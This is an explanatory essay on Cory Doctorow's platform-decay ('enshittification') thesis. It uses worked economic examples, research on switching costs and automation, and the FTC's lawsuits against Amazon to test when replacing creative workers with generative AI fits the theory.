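# Enshittification and AI cost cutting in the creative industries

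## What the platform-decay thesis says

Enshittification, or platform decay, is a theory of how online services get worse and who profits when they do. Cory Doctorow, a Canadian-born novelist, journalist and digital-rights campaigner, developed it in essays from 2022 onwards and in a book published in October 2025. In his account, a platform first treats its users well. Once they cannot easily leave, it makes the service worse for them in order to please the businesses that want to reach them. When those businesses also depend on the platform, it takes the value from both groups for itself.

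Many people now use "enshittification" for almost any product that disappoints them. That includes the songs, narration, articles and game art that companies make with generative AI (software that produces text, sound and images on request) in place of paid creative workers. Some of these cases may fit the theory, while others may be plain cost cutting. Telling them apart requires a few terms from economics.

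### Basic terms

A platform is a service that connects groups of people and sets the rules for their dealings, as Uber does with passengers and drivers. A platform that connects two groups runs a two-sided market, such as Amazon's Marketplace, where the two sides are shoppers and merchants. Doctorow calls the people on the paying or supplying side "business customers". They include sellers, advertisers, publishers and musicians, who reach users through the platform.

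A service has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. In *Social Quitting*, Doctorow (2023) gives the example of Facebook. People joined because their friends were there, which gave other friends a reason to follow. Switching costs are what a person loses by leaving, such as money, effort, contacts or purchases. Someone who bought audiobooks that play only in Amazon's apps loses them if they delete the apps.

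People are locked in when their switching costs are so high that they stay after the terms worsen. In a companion blog post, also called *Social Quitting*, Doctorow imagines a parent who dislikes Facebook but keeps an account because the child's baseball league enrols players there. Companies also build lock-in on purpose. Doctorow cites a message to Mark Zuckerberg from Facebook's product manager for photos as evidence that the company paid for features to make leaving harder.

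Surplus is the value a transaction creates beyond its cost. Suppose a ride is worth $20 to a passenger, and the driver's time and fuel cost $8. The trip creates $12 of surplus, and the fare and the driver's pay determine who gets how much of it.

### From a joke to a theory

Doctorow first used the word "enshittification" in 2022, in an angry post about the travel-review site Tripadvisor. He recalled in *Dirty words are politically potent* (2024) that the amusement over the word died down in less than a day. It caught on only after he attached a theory to it. Dan Sinker had already written about Facebook's "enshittening" in Esquire in 2018, according to Current Affairs' *Why the Internet is Turning to Shit*.

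Doctorow's theory took shape in November 2022. In *Social Quitting*, which first appeared online that month, he used the word "enshittification" for what high switching costs had allowed Facebook and Twitter to do to their users. *How monopoly enshittified Amazon*, posted on 28 November, argued that control over buyers gives a company control over sellers: if most members of Prime, Amazon's paid delivery scheme, begin and end their shopping on Amazon, merchants have to sell there on whatever terms it sets. Economists call this monopsony, or buyer power, meaning that a few purchasers can hold down what they pay. Doctorow also wrote there that platforms were treating creators as Amazon treated its sellers, and he named Spotify's musicians, Audible's audiobook makers and the streamers on Twitch. The theory therefore included creative workers before generative AI had become a mass product.

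The best-known definition of enshittification comes from Doctorow's *Tiktok's enshittification*, published on 21 January 2023. Doctorow called decay a "seemingly inevitable consequence" of platforms being able to change easily how they share out value, and of their position between buyers and sellers, which makes each group hostage to the other. Wired reprinted the essay, and the American Dialect Society chose "enshittification" as its Word of the Year for 2023.

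A year later, in a Berlin lecture, he addressed why so many services got worse at about the same time, which the stages don't explain. He argued that the restraints on companies had weakened. Doctorow (2025), in *Enshittification*, keeps that order under medical headings: a "natural history" of the stages, a "pathology" of the mechanism, and an "epidemiology" of its spread. By then he had also mostly stopped presenting decay as inevitable. In the book's introduction, which he published as *An Excerpt from Enshittification*, he blames specific policy decisions by people he thinks the public can name. This matters for testing the theory, which now predicts that a platform will decay only where nothing stops it.

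### The stages, and who gains at each

The ride from the example above shows how the split changes. The figures are invented and leave out the platform's running costs.

| Stage | Passenger pays | Driver receives | Passenger's gain | Driver's gain | Platform's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $9 | $11 | $11 | $3 | –$2 |
| Two | $15 | $15 | $5 | $7 | $0 |
| Three | $19 | $9 | $1 | $1 | $10 |

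In the first stage, investors' money subsidises a service that benefits users. The platform sells below cost, shows few adverts, or gives people what they asked for. According to Doctorow, TikTok built a huge audience by recommending videos based only on what it predicted each viewer would like.

In stage two, business customers gain at users' expense. Doctorow relied on reporting by Emily Baker-White of Forbes, who found that TikTok staff used a "heating" tool to push videos from chosen accounts into millions of feeds. TikTok told viewers that an algorithm filled those feeds by predicting their interests. Each heated video gave a performer or brand a free audience, but took a place that a better match might have had. Doctorow compared the performer to the one fairground customer the stallholder lets win a giant teddy bear, because carrying it around all day attracts other customers.

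In stage three, users and business customers both lose and shareholders gain. The platform charges business customers for reach it used to give them for free, and it gives users still less of what they came for. In January 2023, Doctorow predicted that this would happen to TikTok. His evidence that it happens came from elsewhere, including his own Twitter account. He had about 500,000 followers, but reads of his threads had fallen from hundreds of thousands to hundreds or perhaps thousands, so he paid $8 for a subscription in the hope of reaching people who already followed him. One writer's figures are evidence of lost reach, but they cannot establish that Twitter caused the loss in order to sell subscriptions.

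Digital platforms can do all this because they can change prices, rankings and pay from moment to moment and for each person separately, which Doctorow (2024) calls "twiddling" in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*. A shop would need a huge number of clerks to do the same.

The table holds the total at $12 throughout, which overstates it for stage three. A feed full of unwanted adverts is worth less to its readers, so some of the value they lose is not gained by anyone else.

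Doctorow's definition ends with the platform's death, which is why Washington Monthly's *The Cory Doctorow Doctrine* (2025) counts four steps where he usually counts three. He argues that a company in stage three leaves users and business customers just enough value to stay. A scandal or a new rival can then be enough to make some leave, and network effects work in reverse as each departure gives others a reason to go.

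The evidence so far counts against the prediction that decaying platforms collapse. *Social Quitting* opened with a mass exodus from Facebook and Twitter, but a critic noted in Pixel Envy's *Cory Doctorow Turned His Word of the Year Into a Whole Book* that Meta, Facebook's owner, reported growing numbers of Facebook users in the following quarters. The same critic could not see what Doctorow meant by calling Amazon "terminal", since it is one of the most valuable companies in the world. A platform can evidently squeeze both its users and its business customers for years and prosper. Collapse is best treated as a separate prediction, because a case can fit the rest of the theory without it.

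### Four restraints

In *My McLuhan lecture on enshittification*, Doctorow (2024) argues that technology executives always pushed as far as they could, but that four forces used to restrain them. He does not think the executives became greedier.

Competition restrains companies when they fear losing customers to a rival. Doctorow blames its decline on decades of lax enforcement against mergers, and one of his examples is Facebook's purchase of Instagram when Facebook users were moving there. Regulation restrains companies when they expect fines to exceed what they can make by cheating. He argues that this restraint declined along with competition, because five companies can agree on what to tell a legislature and hundreds cannot. He also points to forum shopping in Europe. The largest American platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, which by his count handles fewer than 20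 major privacy cases a year, compared with more than 500 in Germany.

Interoperability, which he usually calls self-help, is the ability of users and rival firms to write software that works with a service or undoes its worst features. Facebook grew this way by giving people leaving MySpace, then the largest social network, a program that logged in to their old accounts and fetched their messages.

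Doctorow explains the restraint with a boardroom calculation. Someone proposes making adverts 20% more invasive, which would raise revenue per user by 2%. If a fifth of users respond by installing an ad-blocker, the company earns 2% more from the others but nothing from that fifth, so its revenue falls by about 18%. Blocking adverts in a phone app, however, means breaking encryption first. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes that a crime, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence. Few app users can therefore block the adverts, and the company keeps the extra 2%.

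The last restraint was the bargaining power of technology workers. Doctorow describes each step of decay as the outcome of an argument at a planning meeting, where one person proposes to make the product worse and others may object. Engineers could risk objecting while they were scarce. They had few unions, but as Doctorow wrote in *The enshittification of tech jobs* (2025), an engineer who quit in the morning could have a better job by lunchtime. Employers had also urged them to see the work as a mission, which made them resent orders to spoil it.

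### Two places for layoffs

Layoffs can enter this theory in two quite different ways, and discussions of AI and creative jobs often run them together.

Workers may be one of the groups that a platform locks in, and Doctorow's main example is Uber's drivers. Drivers who turn down many jobs get higher offers, and some give up their other work as a result. As they start to accept more jobs, the pricing software lowers their pay in small steps, a practice that the scholar Veena Dubal named "algorithmic wage discrimination". Doctorow (2025) also praised a paper by the economist Pavlina Tcherneva that applies his three stages to employment in general.

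However, a dismissal fits this role awkwardly, because platforms extract value from people who stay. The theory applies better to workers who remain or come back on worse terms. Doctorow repeats one such case from the Wall Street Journal, in which Meta dismissed a recruiter and immediately rehired them on a short-term contract without merit pay, stock or any prospect of promotion.

Layoffs may also cause platform decay, which harms users and business customers, by removing a check on management. In *Tech Workers Versus Enshittification*, a 2025 column for Communications of the ACM, Doctorow counts 260,000 technology layoffs in 2023 and another 160,000 in 2024, and concludes that they destroyed workers' power to refuse management's demands.

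He had declared Amazon enshittified in November 2022 and Facebook terminally so in January 2023, before nearly all of the layoffs he counts. The layoffs may have made matters worse since, but they cannot explain how those two companies reached that state. The argument also applies less to freelance narrators and illustrators than to product engineers, who can hold up a bad decision. Freelancers rarely take part in such decisions, so dismissing them, whatever harm it does them, leaves management about as free as before.

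### The strict sense and the loose one

"Enshittification" strictly means the staged transfer of value from users to business customers and then to the platform, but it is also used loosely to mean, in Doctorow's paraphrase, "something that is bad". He welcomes the loose use. He reasons that if ten million people use the word carelessly and a tenth of them look up the theory, a million people will have joined a debate that used to be limited to specialists. In a footnote to the book's introduction, he tells readers they may use the word as they like.

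Compact's reviewer admired much of the book but found it jarring that an author who analyzes corporate degradation would encourage readers to degrade the language. Pixel Envy's critic complained that people had stretched the word "enshittification" from online services to the offline world and then to "absolutely everything".

Using "enshittification" for anything bad creates a more serious practical problem, because no one can then show that a bad outcome doesn't qualify. If a newspaper replaces its illustrators with generated pictures, the paper may be uglier and the illustrators poorer, which is enough to meet the loose definition. The strict definition also requires evidence that readers or illustrators could not easily leave. That evidence affects the choice of remedy, because much of what Doctorow proposes, such as a right to leave a platform without losing one's contacts and purchases,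 does nothing for a reader who can already cancel.

### Five tests

The five tests here are an interpretation of Doctorow's argument, which he has not set out as a checklist. Each is worded so that a company can fail it. The first four concern platform decay in general, and the fifth adds AI.

1. The company stands between two groups and sets terms for each. A studio that hires artists and sells the finished game is an ordinary producer, even if it treats both artists and players badly.
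2. Users cannot leave cheaply. They would have to lose purchases, contacts or something else of value. Annoyance at having to cancel is too little.
3. Suppliers or workers cannot leave cheaply. The usual reason is that the audience is on the platform and hard to reach any other way.
4. The service or the terms got worse for the people who could not leave. This needs a before and an after, such as a higher price, lower pay per unit of work or a measured fall in quality. A service that was always poor does not qualify.
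5. The company gained, and AI was the means. Both halves need evidence, since a company can profit from a price rise that has nothing to do with AI, and it can also spend heavily on AI and lose money.

A company that fails the second or third test may still have done harm, but something else must explain it, perhaps falling demand, a bad forecast or an employer's ordinary wish to pay less. The fifth test is likely to be the hardest for outsiders to settle, because companies seldom publish how much a particular use of AI saved them.

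## Why a company would let its service get worse

A company that makes its service worse risks losing paying customers, so the thesis must explain when that risk is profitable. Economists have worked out much of the answer since the 1980s in research on switching costs. A two-period example with round numbers is enough to illustrate their reasoning.

### A bargain, then a squeeze

Suppose a company spends $5 a period to serve one user, who values the service at $10. Rivals sell an equally good service at cost, for $5. Once the user has signed up, moving to a rival costs them $4 in lost files, time and effort.

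In the second period, the company can charge $9. A user who left would pay a rival $5 and bear the $4 switching cost, which also comes to $9, so leaving gains them nothing. The company earns $4.

Every company can foresee that $4 profit and wants to collect it, so they compete for the new user by cutting the first price. They will go as low as $1, where a $4 loss in the first period cancels the profit in the second. The user therefore pays $1 and then $9. The total is $10, which is what two periods of service cost to provide and what the user would have paid if switching had been free and the price had been $5 each time.

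A later squeeze does not by itself prove overall harm, because users may have been compensated in advance. In this example, the price rises ninefold in the second period, the user cannot leave cheaply and the company makes a profit of 80% on cost, yet the user loses nothing over the two periods combined.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a long survey of the theory, gives the general version. If serving the customer costs the company c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching companies costs the customer s, the first price is c₁ − s and the second is c₂ + s. The two prices add up to c₁ + c₂, so the switching cost changes only the timing of the payments. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs", and their everyday example is a bank that gives presents to people who open an account. In this simple model, competition between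 far-sighted companies protects even customers who don't foresee the price rise.

### Assumptions behind the equal total

The result depends on several companies competing for the user at the start. A company with no rival in the first period has no reason to charge $1, and its later profit is then simply a gain at the user's expense.

Companies must also be able to give users the whole discount up front, which is hard when a service is cheap to run. Suppose serving the user costs $2 instead of $5, and rivals charge $2. The company can charge $6 later, so competition should push the first price down to minus $2. Few companies will pay people to sign up, because some would take the money and never come back. If the first price stops at zero, the user pays $6 in total for service that cost $4, and the company keeps the difference. Many online services cost very little per user, so this exception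 applies widely.

Companies may also compete on something other than price. If each spends its expected $4 on advertising, the user pays $5 and then $9, and the company still makes no profit. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, adds that the price pattern can distort what people buy even when the total is fair. If a printer sells below cost and its ink is expensive, a buyer may choose too good a printer and then print too little.

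The example also has only one user, who gets the bargain and later pays for it. With network effects, these can be different people. Companies court early users because their presence attracts others, and those who join later may pay the high price without ever having had the low one. Farrell and Klemperer note that such competition can be efficient and still raise questions about who gains. On a two-sided platform, the gap between those who gain and those who lose may be even wider if passengers had the cheap rides and drivers bear the later cuts.

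Finally, the company in the example can charge new and old customers different prices. Many companies have to set one price for both, so they must weigh attracting new customers with a low price against exploiting existing ones with a high price. Large companies lean towards the high price. Customers who understand this respond less to a price cut, because a company that wins many customers today will have more reason to charge them heavily later. Price cuts then win fewer customers, so companies make fewer of them.

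For these reasons Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise prices and profits, so the equal total is a benchmark that seldom describes real markets. However, Klemperer found little convincing data on profits, apart from laboratory experiments that support the same conclusion. Switching costs are also hard to measure. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal by the economist Matthew Shum, who put the average cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any brand. People who change cereal don't lose files or friends, so that figure must include habit and taste. A high estimate therefore does not establish the kind of lock-in that the second of the five tests requires.

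### What AI changes

Farrell and Klemperer point out that a company can exploit its users through low quality just as it can through high prices, and that a promise about future prices does not solve the problem if nobody can write a contract about future quality. Generative AI makes lowering quality more attractive where it does the same work more cheaply but less well.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of serving a user from $5 to $3, but the user values the result at $7 instead of $10. Rivals still sell the original version for $5. A user who leaves gets something worth $10 for $5 but bears $4 in switching costs, for a net gain of $1. Users will therefore stay as long as the AI version leaves them at least $1 better off, which it does at any price up to $6.

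Whether AI pays depends on what the company was charging before. In the table, it can lower its price but cannot raise it.

| Price before AI | Price after AI | Company's profit, before and after | User's gain, before and after | Does the company adopt AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | $0, then $2 | $5, then $2 | Yes |
| $7 | $6 | $2, then $3 | $3, then $1 | Yes |
| $9 | $6 | $4, then $3 | $1, then $1 | No |

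The company that charges $9 already charges as much as its users' switching costs allow. If it makes the service worth $3 less to them, it saves only $2 but must cut the price by $3 to keep them, so it leaves the service as it is.

A company whose price is stuck at $5 has not used that $4 of lock-in. If it cuts quality, its users lose $3, which is not enough to make them leave, and the company keeps the $2 it saves. The total value created falls by $1. If switching were free, the same users would leave at once for a rival that offers them a gain of $5, and the cut would not be profitable.

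The company in the middle row adopts AI and lowers its price, but its users still lose $2 each. An outsider who saw only the price cut might think the users had gained.

Not every fall in quality is harmful. If AI saved $2 and made the service only $1 worse, all three companies would adopt it and the total value would rise. Users could still lose, because a company with a stuck price doesn't have to pass the saving on to them.

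Users can also be better off when a company can't raise its price, even if the service gets worse as a result. If the company charging $5 were free to set its price, it would keep the original service and charge $9, leaving users a gain of $1. With the price fixed at $5 and the service worse, they gain $2.

### Where harmful cuts are likeliest

The example implies that companies will make harmful AI cuts mostly where they cannot raise the price. Free services are the clearest case, since a company that began to charge might lose most of its users. *Pricing and investment by a two-sided monopoly platform* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Hoàng, 2026) summarises a similar finding from Choi and Jeon's 2023 model of a monopoly platform. In that model, a platform that can charge users favours them over advertisers in its design choices more than would be best for society, while one that must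 let users in free favours advertisers too much.

The same danger arises when users cannot see the loss. Suppose the company charging $9 brings in AI and its users do not notice. It can keep its price, so its profit rises from $4 to $6, while users pay $9 for something worth $7 to them. They would leave if they knew, but the company keeps the extra profit until they find out. Hidden cuts in quality therefore require less lock-in than open ones, and a company in a competitive market might be tempted to make them too.

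*Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) qualifies the prediction about prices for a monopolist that sells several versions of a product. Such a company has a reason to keep its cheap version poor, so that people who would pay more do not settle for it. A legal ceiling on prices lowers quality for the buyers willing to pay the most but raises it for those willing to pay little. A company that has a free and a paid version and cannot raise its price might likewise cut quality mainly in the paid one.

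The example also leaves out people who have not yet signed up. They have no switching costs, so they will choose a rival if the AI version at $5 is worth only $7 to them. A company that depends on new users has more to lose from an open cut than one whose audience has stopped growing.

### Which users a monopolist listens to

Low quality can also have causes other than lock-in. In 1975 the economist A. Michael Spence analysed a monopolist that chooses both the quality and the price of its product, and traced the problem to prices not fully reflecting how much customers value quality. When a company improves its product, it can raise the price only by as much as its most hesitant customers will pay, though customers who were going to buy anyway may value the improvement far more.

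Suppose an audiobook service has 100 subscribers, each willing to pay $10 for books read by a synthetic voice. Half would pay $3 more for a human reader, and the rest would pay 50 cents more. Together they value human readers at $175, and the readers would cost the company $100. But the company can raise its price by only 50 cents without losing half its subscribers, and that would bring in just $50 more. Charging $13 would leave only the half who value human readers most, and revenue would fall from $1,000 to $650. The company therefore uses the synthetic voice.

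A company can also provide higher quality than is worth the expense. Suppose half of its 100 subscribers would pay $8 for the synthetic voice and $11 for a human one, while the other half would pay $12 for either. Human readers now cost $2 per subscriber. With synthetic voices, the company charges $8 and takes $800. With human ones, it charges $11 and keeps $900 after paying the readers. It therefore hires human readers, even though they cost $200 and the subscribers value the difference at only $150. *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (Sibly, 2003) recounts that Spence and another economist, Eytan Sheshinski, found that a monopolist's quality can be either too low or too high.

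Sibly then identifies a common case in which a monopolist supplies too little quality, under either of two standard assumptions about costs. This happens when people value quality but don't use more of the product because of it. His example is water pressure, which a household wants for fighting fires even if it doesn't use more water as a result. A deep back catalogue that subscribers like to have but rarely use may be similar.

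*A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2010) extends the argument to platforms. A profit-maximising platform considers what its most hesitant users gain from the other side of the market and neglects what its committed users gain. Moraga-González and colleagues add investment to a related model. They find that a monopoly platform always invests too little, for both sides, in features that make dealings between them more valuable, such as search and matching.

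The model also covers app stores, where the platform sells devices to users and takes a commission from developers. For a given level of investment, the price of the device may be too high or too low, but the commission is always too high. Capping the commission doesn't always help users, because the platform may cut its investment so much that they end up worse off.

Spence's argument is about the level of a monopolist's quality, which may be low from the first day, while the platform-decay thesis is about how quality changes. AI can link the two by giving the company a new, cheaper version of its product. Quality may then drop once, without an earlier period of generosity or lock-in. To distinguish this from platform decay, one would ask why committed users stay. Spence's subscribers stay because even the poorer service is worth its price to them and nobody else offers a better one, whereas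 users of a decaying platform stay because they would lose something they already have by leaving.

### Stagnation, collapse and ruinous competition

In *The General Theory of Enshittification*, the economist Paul Krugman presents a small mathematical model of a business with network effects. The company first offers good value to build up its customer base, then exploits those customers once there are enough of them. In the model, it does this by suddenly raising the price just enough to stop the customer base from growing, but not enough to drive customers away.

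Krugman left quality out of the model, so it cannot show whether a company would choose a worse service over a higher price. He thought real companies might squeeze more gradually to avoid notice, though he was struck by how suddenly Uber had become profitable. He also argued that Doctorow's account is too narrow, because the same logic should apply to any business with network effects, including makers of electric cars. Older economists called the first step "penetration pricing".

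The main disagreement is about the ending, in which the platform dies. Krugman suspects this is wishful thinking and cites Facebook, whose user numbers had levelled off without crashing. In his model, a company has a reason to stop squeezing its customers before they leave.

Paul Belleflamme, an economist who studies platforms, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument in *Are digital platforms bound to decay?* (2025). He accepts that platforms favour different groups at different times, but objects to the claim that a platform can take "all the value" for itself. Users and suppliers create that value by dealing with each other, so a platform that drives some of them away has less to take. In his shorter version, *"Enshittification", Explained*, he judges a platform's terms over the whole relationship. As in the two-period example, generous terms followed by harder ones may be acceptable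 if the total value keeps growing, but exploitation becomes a real risk when the early terms were only slightly generous and the later ones are much harder.

Quality can also be hard for a company to control when users help create what the service offers. Zhang (2025), in *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content*, models two platforms whose users supply the posts, and assumes that the people who care most about quality also post the best material. When the platforms differ in size, the people who care most about a large audience gather on the bigger one, and its average post is worse. This result depends on the assumption about who posts well, but it suggests that some declines in quality may not be management decisions. Zhang also argues that heavy advertising can drive the best contributors away, so the lasting damage may exceed the annoyance of the adverts.

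Belleflamme describes two causes of decay. The first is the familiar case of a near-monopoly that fills its feeds with adverts, tilts its rankings towards paying clients and neglects security. Because users on one side of a platform often pay nothing, he expects a near-monopoly to lower quality more than it raises prices. The second cause, his most useful addition, is competition that is too fierce. In China, the food-delivery companies Meituan, Ele.me and JD.com spent billions on discounts. Customers were delighted at first, but the companies squeezed restaurants, pushed down riders' pay and eroded their own profits. Treating riders worse can then make deliveries worse for customers.

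This kind of price war would meet the fourth test, since terms got worse for restaurants and riders. It fails the fifth because the companies did not gain, and it probably fails the second, since a customer can open another delivery app in seconds. The remedy also differs, because more competition may help against a monopolist but could make a price war worse.

### So-so automation

Three rival explanations to platform decay could explain why a company replaces creative workers, and none requires a platform to be involved. One comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who study how automation affects demand for labour.

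Automation affects demand for workers in two opposing ways, as NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* explains. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which reduces the need for workers (the displacement effect). Automation also makes production cheaper or better, which can expand the business and create work elsewhere in it (the productivity effect). Workers as a group may gain or lose, depending on which effect is larger.

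"So-so technologies" displace workers as other automation does but raise productivity very little. Suppose software does for $4.80 what an employee did for $5. The company saves 20 cents and the employee loses $5. The price can fall by 20 cents at most, so the company gains few new customers and has little reason to hire anyone else. Acemoglu's example, in a World Economic Forum article (2020), is the supermarket self-checkout. It saves wages without making the task more efficient, because the customer now does the work. "Nobody's enthusiastic about going one-by-one through their items at checkout," he said.

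In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed three decades of slower growth in American employment to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, to slower creation of new tasks for people, and to slower productivity growth. Those decades ended before generative AI, so the pattern does not depend on it.

So-so automation can look very much like platform decay, since workers lose their jobs and customers get a worse service. But platform decay depends on lock-in, whereas a shopper who hates self-checkout can go to another shop. The best evidence would come from comparing companies whose customers can easily leave with companies whose users are locked in. If both groups adopt the same AI tools equally quickly and cut quality equally far, lock-in is not what drives the change. So-so automation should also barely change profits, whereas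 a company that exploits locked-in users should earn noticeably more from each of them.

### Cost cutting in a shrinking market

A company may also cut costs because it has already lost customers. For example, a magazine might spend $1,000 a week on staff and have 200 readers who each pay $5 a week. If 75 of them leave for free videos, its weekly income falls to $625. It then has to save $375 a week or close, and it may use AI to make the savings. The articles get worse and people lose their jobs, but the owner is no richer.

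The order of events helps to distinguish a shrinking market from platform decay. In a shrinking market, income falls before companies make cuts. Profit stays flat or falls, and similar companies cut at about the same time whether or not they use AI. On a decaying platform, the number of users holds up while the service gets worse, and profit per user rises.

If the magazine lost its readers because a platform stopped sending them, the platform may be decaying while the magazine, one of its business customers, is only trying to survive. The two companies then need to be judged separately.

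### Buyer power over creative workers

Buyer power can lower pay without making the product worse for customers. Suppose an illustration is worth $300 to a publisher, and the illustrator could earn $100 doing something else in the same time. If many publishers compete for a few good illustrators, the fee will approach $300. If only one publisher buys such work, it can offer little more than $100, and its readers will still see the same picture.

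AI lowers illustrators' fees more where publishers have been competing for their work than where there is only one publisher. Suppose a publisher can generate a picture that is worth $180 to it after costs. It will then pay an illustrator no more than $120, since at any higher fee the generated picture is the better deal. Where publishers used to compete, the fee drops from nearly $300 to $120. Where a single publisher was already paying about $100, the fee hardly changes, because it was already close to the least an illustrator would accept. The company at $9 in the earlier example was in a similar position with its users.

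Comparing fees before and after AI could show whether low pay is due to buyer power or to AI replacing the work. If pay was already low where there were few buyers, and stayed about the same, buyer power is the better explanation. If pay fell most where many buyers had been competing, AI is the more likely cause.

Buyer power is also part of Doctorow's theory, so finding it can help a case pass the third test, but the second and fourth tests still require other evidence. If narrators' pay falls while listeners get equally good recordings at the same price and can cancel without losing anything, buyer power over labour alone explains the case.

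## Amazon and Facebook: the pattern before generative AI

Doctorow developed the platform-decay thesis by describing Amazon and Facebook, so it should fit them better than any later case. Both companies had made most of the changes he objects to before generative AI became a mass product, so the first four tests matter most here. Much of the evidence comes from three lawsuits by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. One is against Meta, Facebook's owner; a judge ruled for Meta, and the FTC has appealed. The other two are against Amazon, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

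### From the best match to the paid place

*The Dual Decays of Enshittification* (Caridi-Doyle, 2024) summarises Doctorow's account, in which Amazon first attracted shoppers with cheap goods, sold at a loss, and with search results that suited them. Amazon (2026) supports the part about search in a statement on its advertising business, which explains that its early results favoured products with many reviews, good reviews, and high rates of clicks and purchases. Amazon began selling adverts in its shop in 2006.

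Amazon says that adverts solved a problem for shoppers. The old ranking rewarded products that were already popular, so new ones rarely appeared near the top. People who searched for a USB cable saw cables that had sold well for years. Only adverts showed them portable charging banks, which many of them turned out to want. This is a reasonable argument for letting newcomers pay to be seen, but a weaker one for making established sellers pay too, to keep a place they had earned.

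Amazon took in $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Billions in Penalties From Potential FTC Ad Suit* (2026). The figure includes video and banner adverts as well as sponsored listings in search results.

### Attention rents

The economists Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly have studied how paid placement affects shoppers. Their term "attention rent" means the profit a platform earns by showing users what makes it more money instead of what serves them better.

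Suppose a shopper wants a phone cable and buys whichever one appears first. Cable A is worth $16 to the shopper, sells for $10 and earns its seller $3. Cable B is worth $14, sells for $12 and earns its seller $6. If Amazon ranks by what suits the shopper, A comes first. If it auctions the top place, B's seller can bid up to $6 and A's seller only $3, so B's seller wins the place for about $3.

| | Amazon ranks by best match | Amazon sells the top place |
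|---|---|---|
| Product in first place | A | B |
| Shopper's gain | $6 | $2 |
| Profit of the seller in first place | $3 | $3 |
| Amazon's advertising income | $0 | $3 |
| Total | $9 | $8 |

The worse cable wins because its higher profit margin pays for the advert. The shopper loses $4, Amazon gains $3, and no one gets the remaining $1.

The shopper in this example is free to leave. Amazon earns the $3 because the shopper trusts the order of the results and doesn't scroll down. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato argue similarly in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* that people who rely on a platform's rankings may keep clicking on inferior adverts. They call a platform dominant when it can disregard much of what it knows about products and still profit. Attention rents therefore resemble the hidden cuts in quality that a company can make even when its users are free to leave.

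In *Behind the Clicks*, a companion working paper, Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023) analysed Amazon search results from 2023 to examine whether the company can profit from how it arranges them. Results from a single year can show what paid placement does to a page, but they can't establish that the page used to be better, which the fourth test requires. Doctorow still adopted the idea in *Big Tech's "attention rents"* (2023).

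### Amazon's answer about relevance

Amazon replies that it doesn't simply sell places to the highest bidder. In 2014 it began testing machine-learning models, an older kind of AI that learns from past data, to predict how useful a shopper would find each advert. By 2019 it was using them to choose all the adverts shown in its shop, and it says that about 92% of the adverts it places are not from the highest bidder.

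A standard way to combine bids and relevance is to multiply them. Suppose shoppers are three times as likely to click on cable A as on cable B. A's bid of $3 then counts as $9 against B's $6, and A returns to first place. In this type of auction the winner pays just enough to stay ahead, so A pays $2.

The shopper again gets the better cable, but A's seller now pays $2 for a place that used to be free. Relevance scores can protect shoppers while sellers still pay rent, which they may then recover by raising their prices.

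Amazon also estimates that, compared with an auction that ranks adverts by bid alone, its method makes shoppers 58% more likely to see adverts for products they would consider clicking on or buying. A comparison with the unpaid results that the adverts push down the page would be a better test of whether shoppers have lost out.

### The competition case

The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it illegally maintained a monopoly. It also alleged that Amazon's charges, including those for advertising that sellers can hardly do without, take close to half of many sellers' revenue (FTC, 2023). *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026), an article critical of the company, reports complaints from sellers that its fees and policies have become worse since the lawsuit began.

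Amazon staff called irrelevant adverts "defects", according to the complaint. Fortune (2023) quoted the allegation that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told executives at a key meeting to "accept more defects" because the adverts were so profitable. The complaint also alleged that advertising revenue "eclipsed the revenue lost by degrading consumers' shopping experience", and that senior executives agreed they would be "crazy not to" show more adverts.

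If a court accepts this account, it will be unusually direct evidence for Doctorow's third stage, because it would show that managers knew they were making the service worse, compared the gain with the loss and went ahead. Amazon disputed the claim about defects in a statement that GeekWire printed. The plaintiff also selected the quotations from internal documents, and Amazon will have a chance to put them in context at trial.

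The case also concerns prices outside Amazon. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports the FTC's claim that until 2019 Amazon's contracts expressly forbade sellers to offer discounts elsewhere. The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has used software to look for lower prices on other sites, and that when the software finds one, Amazon disqualifies the seller's offer from the "Buy Box", the part of the page through which most purchases go.

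In the cable example, A's seller makes the cable for $7, sells it on Amazon for $10 and pays $2 for the advert, which leaves $1. On its own website, without the advert, it could charge $8.50 and make $1.50. But if charging less there means losing the Buy Box, it may prefer to charge $10 in both places. A shopper who leaves Amazon then finds no lower price. Such a rule would keep shoppers on Amazon by making the alternatives worse, without penalizing those who leave.

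The FTC and the states that joined it say Amazon's rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust. A shop has an honest reason not to promote an offer when its customers could easily find a better one elsewhere, so the court will have to decide how the rules affect prices overall.

Judge John Chun dismissed some of the states' claims in 2024 but let the FTC's case go forward (Fortune, 2024). He did not decide whether the remaining allegations were true. In October 2026 Amazon asked him to dismiss part of the case. The two sides answered each other's requests on 25 November, and their final replies are due on 23 December. Chun is scheduled to try the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, though Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether the trial can start then.

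### The advertising case

The FTC and 22 states brought a separate lawsuit on 31 August 2026 over the prices of Amazon's search adverts. Because it is a consumer-protection case, they need to prove that Amazon misled its advertisers, but not that it has a monopoly.

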